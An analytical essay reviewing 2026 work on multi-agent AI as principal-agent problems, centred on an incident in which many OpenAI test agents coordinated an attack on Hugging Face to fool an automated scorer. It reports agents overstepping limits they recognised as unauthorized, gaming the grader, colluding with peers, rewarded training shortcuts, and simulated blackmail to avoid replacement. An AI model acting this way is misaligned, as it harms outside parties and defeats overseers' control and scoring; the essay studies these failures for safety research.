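Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervisor that splits up a task, gives the parts to several agents and combines their answers. The supervisor may itself be a language model. The argument has four steps:

1. Each agent has information that the supervisor doesn't see, such as the documents it retrieves and the results its tools return.
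2. The supervisor could learn all of this only by reading every step of every agent's work. A person might need longer for that than for the task itself. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.
3. Some information that matters to the task therefore stays hidden from the supervisor.
4. If an agent also has a goal that conflicts with the supervisor's, it may gain by withholding or distorting what it knows.

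Rauba and colleagues apply the principal-agent problem to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal of its own. They treat a system that works against its principal while in use as a case of hidden action, and one that conceals its aims until a company releases it as a case of hidden knowledge. They want designers to borrow remedies from economics, such as screening, audits and performance pay. In their example, the owner of a gold mine earns $1,000 on average when her worker has no reason to exert himself, and about $1,433 if she promises him $100 for a good find. Designers can reward a language model during training, but it isn't paid while in use, so it is hard to say what would take the place of the $100.

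The first three steps are convincing, but they apply equally to a loyal team such as Anna and Ben, who lost money because neither knew the other's number. Rauba and colleagues think such gaps in information cause no problems when goals agree, but team theory contradicts this. Their case for using the theory of incentives therefore depends on the fourth step.

Much of the evidence for that step comes from simulations. In some, a model resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets after learning that it was about to be replaced. They show that a model can act against its principal, but not how often an ordinary agent has anything to gain by doing so. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that "contract" has no clear meaning for an AI agent. This blurs their distinction between the two kinds of scheming, which depends on whether the agent hides something before or after the contract begins.

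### Objectives, information and principals

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes misalignment along three axes. Its main example is software that predicts where crime will occur.

- **Objectives.** The software learns from arrest records, which measure where the police have been more accurately than where crime happens. It sends more officers to the same streets, and they make more arrests there.
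- **Information.** The people who use or live with the predictions may have no way to understand or check them.
- **Principals.** Software that suits a police department may fail the residents, who have the least power to correct it.

An improvement on one axis can make another worse. For example, consulting more residents might make it harder to agree on an objective.

LaCroix thinks conflicting values are neither necessary nor sufficient for agency problems, since a contract can control an agent with different goals if nothing is hidden from the principal, and a loyal agent can still go wrong if something is hidden. But he says this only about human agents. He thinks an AI system has no values of its own, only an objective that people programmed, and that conflict arises because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly.

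The argument is weakest where it assumes that a system's values are whatever its programmers wrote down. The car that learned to avoid orange cones had a correct reward but still pursued a different goal. LaCroix would probably call this an information problem, because he attributes such failures to the principal's inability to observe the system's internal state. However, discovering the car's habit would not by itself stop the car from avoiding cones.

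His axes don't isolate frame gaps either. The gardener's idea of a weed was a poor stand-in for the owner's, which suggests the objectives axis, but the owner also didn't know how the gardener defined a weed, which suggests the information axis.

### Turning a mandate into behaviour

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) argues that the main difficulty is translating a mandate, the authority a principal gives an agent, into the agent's intentions and policies. One example is an assistant that monitors its user's work, messages and health. Within a few minutes it receives a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning should come first, but the family messages should if they say that a child is on the way to hospital. An assistant that interrupts the user three times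 serves them badly, even though it has noticed everything.

The translation can go wrong in several ways. The agent may replace the goal with an incomplete proxy, apply a general rule where this user has an unusual preference, or rely on an outdated memory. If it passes part of the work to another agent, some context may get lost and the second agent may misinterpret its permissions. None of these failures requires self-interest, as Ferreira points out, so this account is close to the cooperative models.

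Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical. Its idea of mistranslation is so broad that it would fit almost any failure, and could even cover a shop assistant who steals from the till. Even if an agent can fail its principal without acting out of self-interest, someone still has to check whether that is what happened in a particular case.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and return a code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages.

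Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report. They attribute about 95% of the activity to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI described the internal model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

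The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. However, the test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

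The agents soon found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They concluded from a published paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. They then looked for ways to fool this scorer and hoped to find information on Hugging Face about how it worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, lists this as the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), however, its own version did not check how an agent got the flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

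Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but then cited its goal of finding a solution. Another reasoned that the user wanted it to attack the test program, not Hugging Face, and paused. A third then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents exchanging messages as the attack grew, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents expected the research into cheating to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

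OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent changed the time by going well beyond the tools OpenAI had meant it to use, and it was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model.

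Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so the evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

A conflict of interest, a frame gap and a badly chosen reward would each leave different signs. A badly chosen reward here is one that taught the agents during training to pass a check by whatever means worked.

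| | Conflict of interest | Frame gap | Badly chosen reward | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the agent sees the act** | Forbidden, but useful for its aim | Allowed | A way to pass, allowed or not | Many agents recognised that it was out of scope. |
| **Where it occurs** | Wherever it serves the aim | Where the instructions have two readings | Where honest work cannot pass | Mostly on tasks that no model had solved |
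| **Whom the agent deceives** | Anyone who could stop it | Nobody | Whatever gives the score | Mainly the automated scorer, and only rarely people |
| **What happened in training** | Not necessarily anything similar | Similar misunderstandings | Similar tricks earned rewards | Similar tricks earned rewards, according to OpenAI |

A frame gap is the least convincing explanation for the attack itself, because many of these agents could state the limit they were crossing, whereas the gardener who pulled up the foxgloves thought he was doing his job. The badly chosen reward fits best, but it doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, since a reward can explain how an agent came to have an aim that differs from its principal's. If training left the model aiming to pass by any means, its aim conflicts with OpenAI's, and Rauba and colleagues are right to see a principal-agent problem.

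The incident gives less support to their example of a model that wants to preserve itself. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. These agents may have had little to lose, since one recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had already ruined its chance of passing. Ending a run is also different from replacing the model.

Misunderstanding still played a part. The agents were wrong about the scorer, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI trains its models to collaborate in some settings. OpenAI also acknowledges that it sometimes wants a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish clever solutions from cheating during training. The agent with the post did exactly what the wording required and was rewarded for that reading. A frame gap during training may therefore have become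 a conflict of interest by the time of the test. To check this, OpenAI would have to compare how the model reasoned about such limits at different stages of training.

All of this relies heavily on the reasoning the models wrote before they acted. Rauba and colleagues note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, and an aim that never appeared in the text would be easy to miss. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying. However, the agents tried hard to disguise their actions and made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is some reason to take the reasoning at face value.

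### Whether clearer instructions would help

The willing gardener worked differently after being told that the soil mattered, but the gardener paid by the bloom did not. One could test AI agents similarly by making their instructions clearer and seeing whether the unwanted behaviour stops.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model taking ExploitGym would break into systems outside the test. It compared the short, generic instructions used in the test with the setup of its coding product, Codex, whose instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level.

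This is a large effect, but the clearer instructions may not have caused all of it, because Codex also has a different harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Even if they did, a model might behave better because it understood the limit, or because the new setup resembled a real product and it expected closer monitoring.

The original instructions already made clear which weakness to use, so the kind of instruction may matter. An agent warned that other methods will fail learns how it will be scored, while an agent told to stay within bounds learns what its principal wants, whatever the score. The agents treated the warning as information about scoring and tried to fool the scorer. This difference could explain why the instruction to stay within bounds worked better, but OpenAI's comparison doesn't establish it.

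A better experiment would vary the instructions and the harness separately and test all four combinations on both possible and impossible tasks. If the agents had simply misunderstood the limit, clearer instructions should reduce the cheating with either harness. The experimenters could also give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the cheating then stopped while the wording about limits stayed the same, that would suggest the reward had caused it. Neither result would reveal an aim that the agent pursues only when it thinks nobody is watching.

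### Measuring alignment and capability separately

An agent may fail its principal because its aims differ from the principal's or because it lacks the skill to achieve the aims they share. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes separate measures for these two failures in delegation games, where each of several principals hands its decisions to its own agent and the agents' choices affect one another.

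In one example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but if both choose the same road, congestion lowers these values to 3 and 0. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the beach road instead, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. Even if each car has exactly the same goals as its passenger and makes the best choice for itself, the passengers do worse on average than they could.

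Sourbut and colleagues use four measures. Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, and individual capability is how well the agent achieves its own aims given what the others do. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another's, and collective capability is how well the agents work together despite their differences.

To measure individual alignment, they first put both utility functions on a common scale. In their experiments, they subtract each function's average and then scale it to length 1. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the results, or

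1 − ½√(2 − 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two utility functions. Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0.

Suppose an agent taking ExploitGym can solve its task honestly, report failure or cheat. The company values these outcomes at 2, 1 and 0, while an agent that aims only to pass assigns them 1, 0 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of values is zero, so alignment is about 0.29. If cheating does so much damage that the company values it at −10, alignment falls to about 0.15, even though the agent's values are the same.

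Individual capability ranges from 0, when an agent does as badly as possible by its own standards, to 1, when it does as well as possible. This measure is difficult to apply to the July incident because it requires knowing the agent's aim, which investigators were still trying to find out. An agent that crashed its own run did badly if its aim was to pass, but may have done well if its aim was to help the group learn about the scorer.

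Sourbut and colleagues estimate their measures from data that include the payoffs of both principals and agents. OpenAI has transcripts and test scores, but these don't directly show what the agents valued. Even with the payoffs, capability is harder to estimate than alignment, because it requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and observing them both alone and together. Wijk and colleagues roughly compared the two settings when they judged that the group reached milestones no single agent of similar ability could have reached. Sourbut and colleagues' model would also need extending, because it gives every principal one agent, while OpenAI had more than a thousand.

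The theory sets an upper limit on how much the principals can lose. One part of this limit shrinks as the agents become better aligned with their principals, another shrinks as they become more capable, and a correction accounts for how much weight each party's interests get. In simulations, the principals did better when any one of the four measures rose while the other three were held at 0.9. But greater capability should not reassure a principal whose agents are poorly aligned, since the agents in July did more damage by working together so well.

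The measures also cannot distinguish a conflict of interest from a frame gap, because they define both parties' preferences over the same list of outcomes. Suppose an agent thinks that copying a hidden answer is a legitimate way to solve a task. If an observer infers the agent's preferences from its choices, using a list that separates solving from cheating, the agent will seem to prefer cheating. It would get the same alignment score as an agent that knows that copying is cheating and doesn't care.
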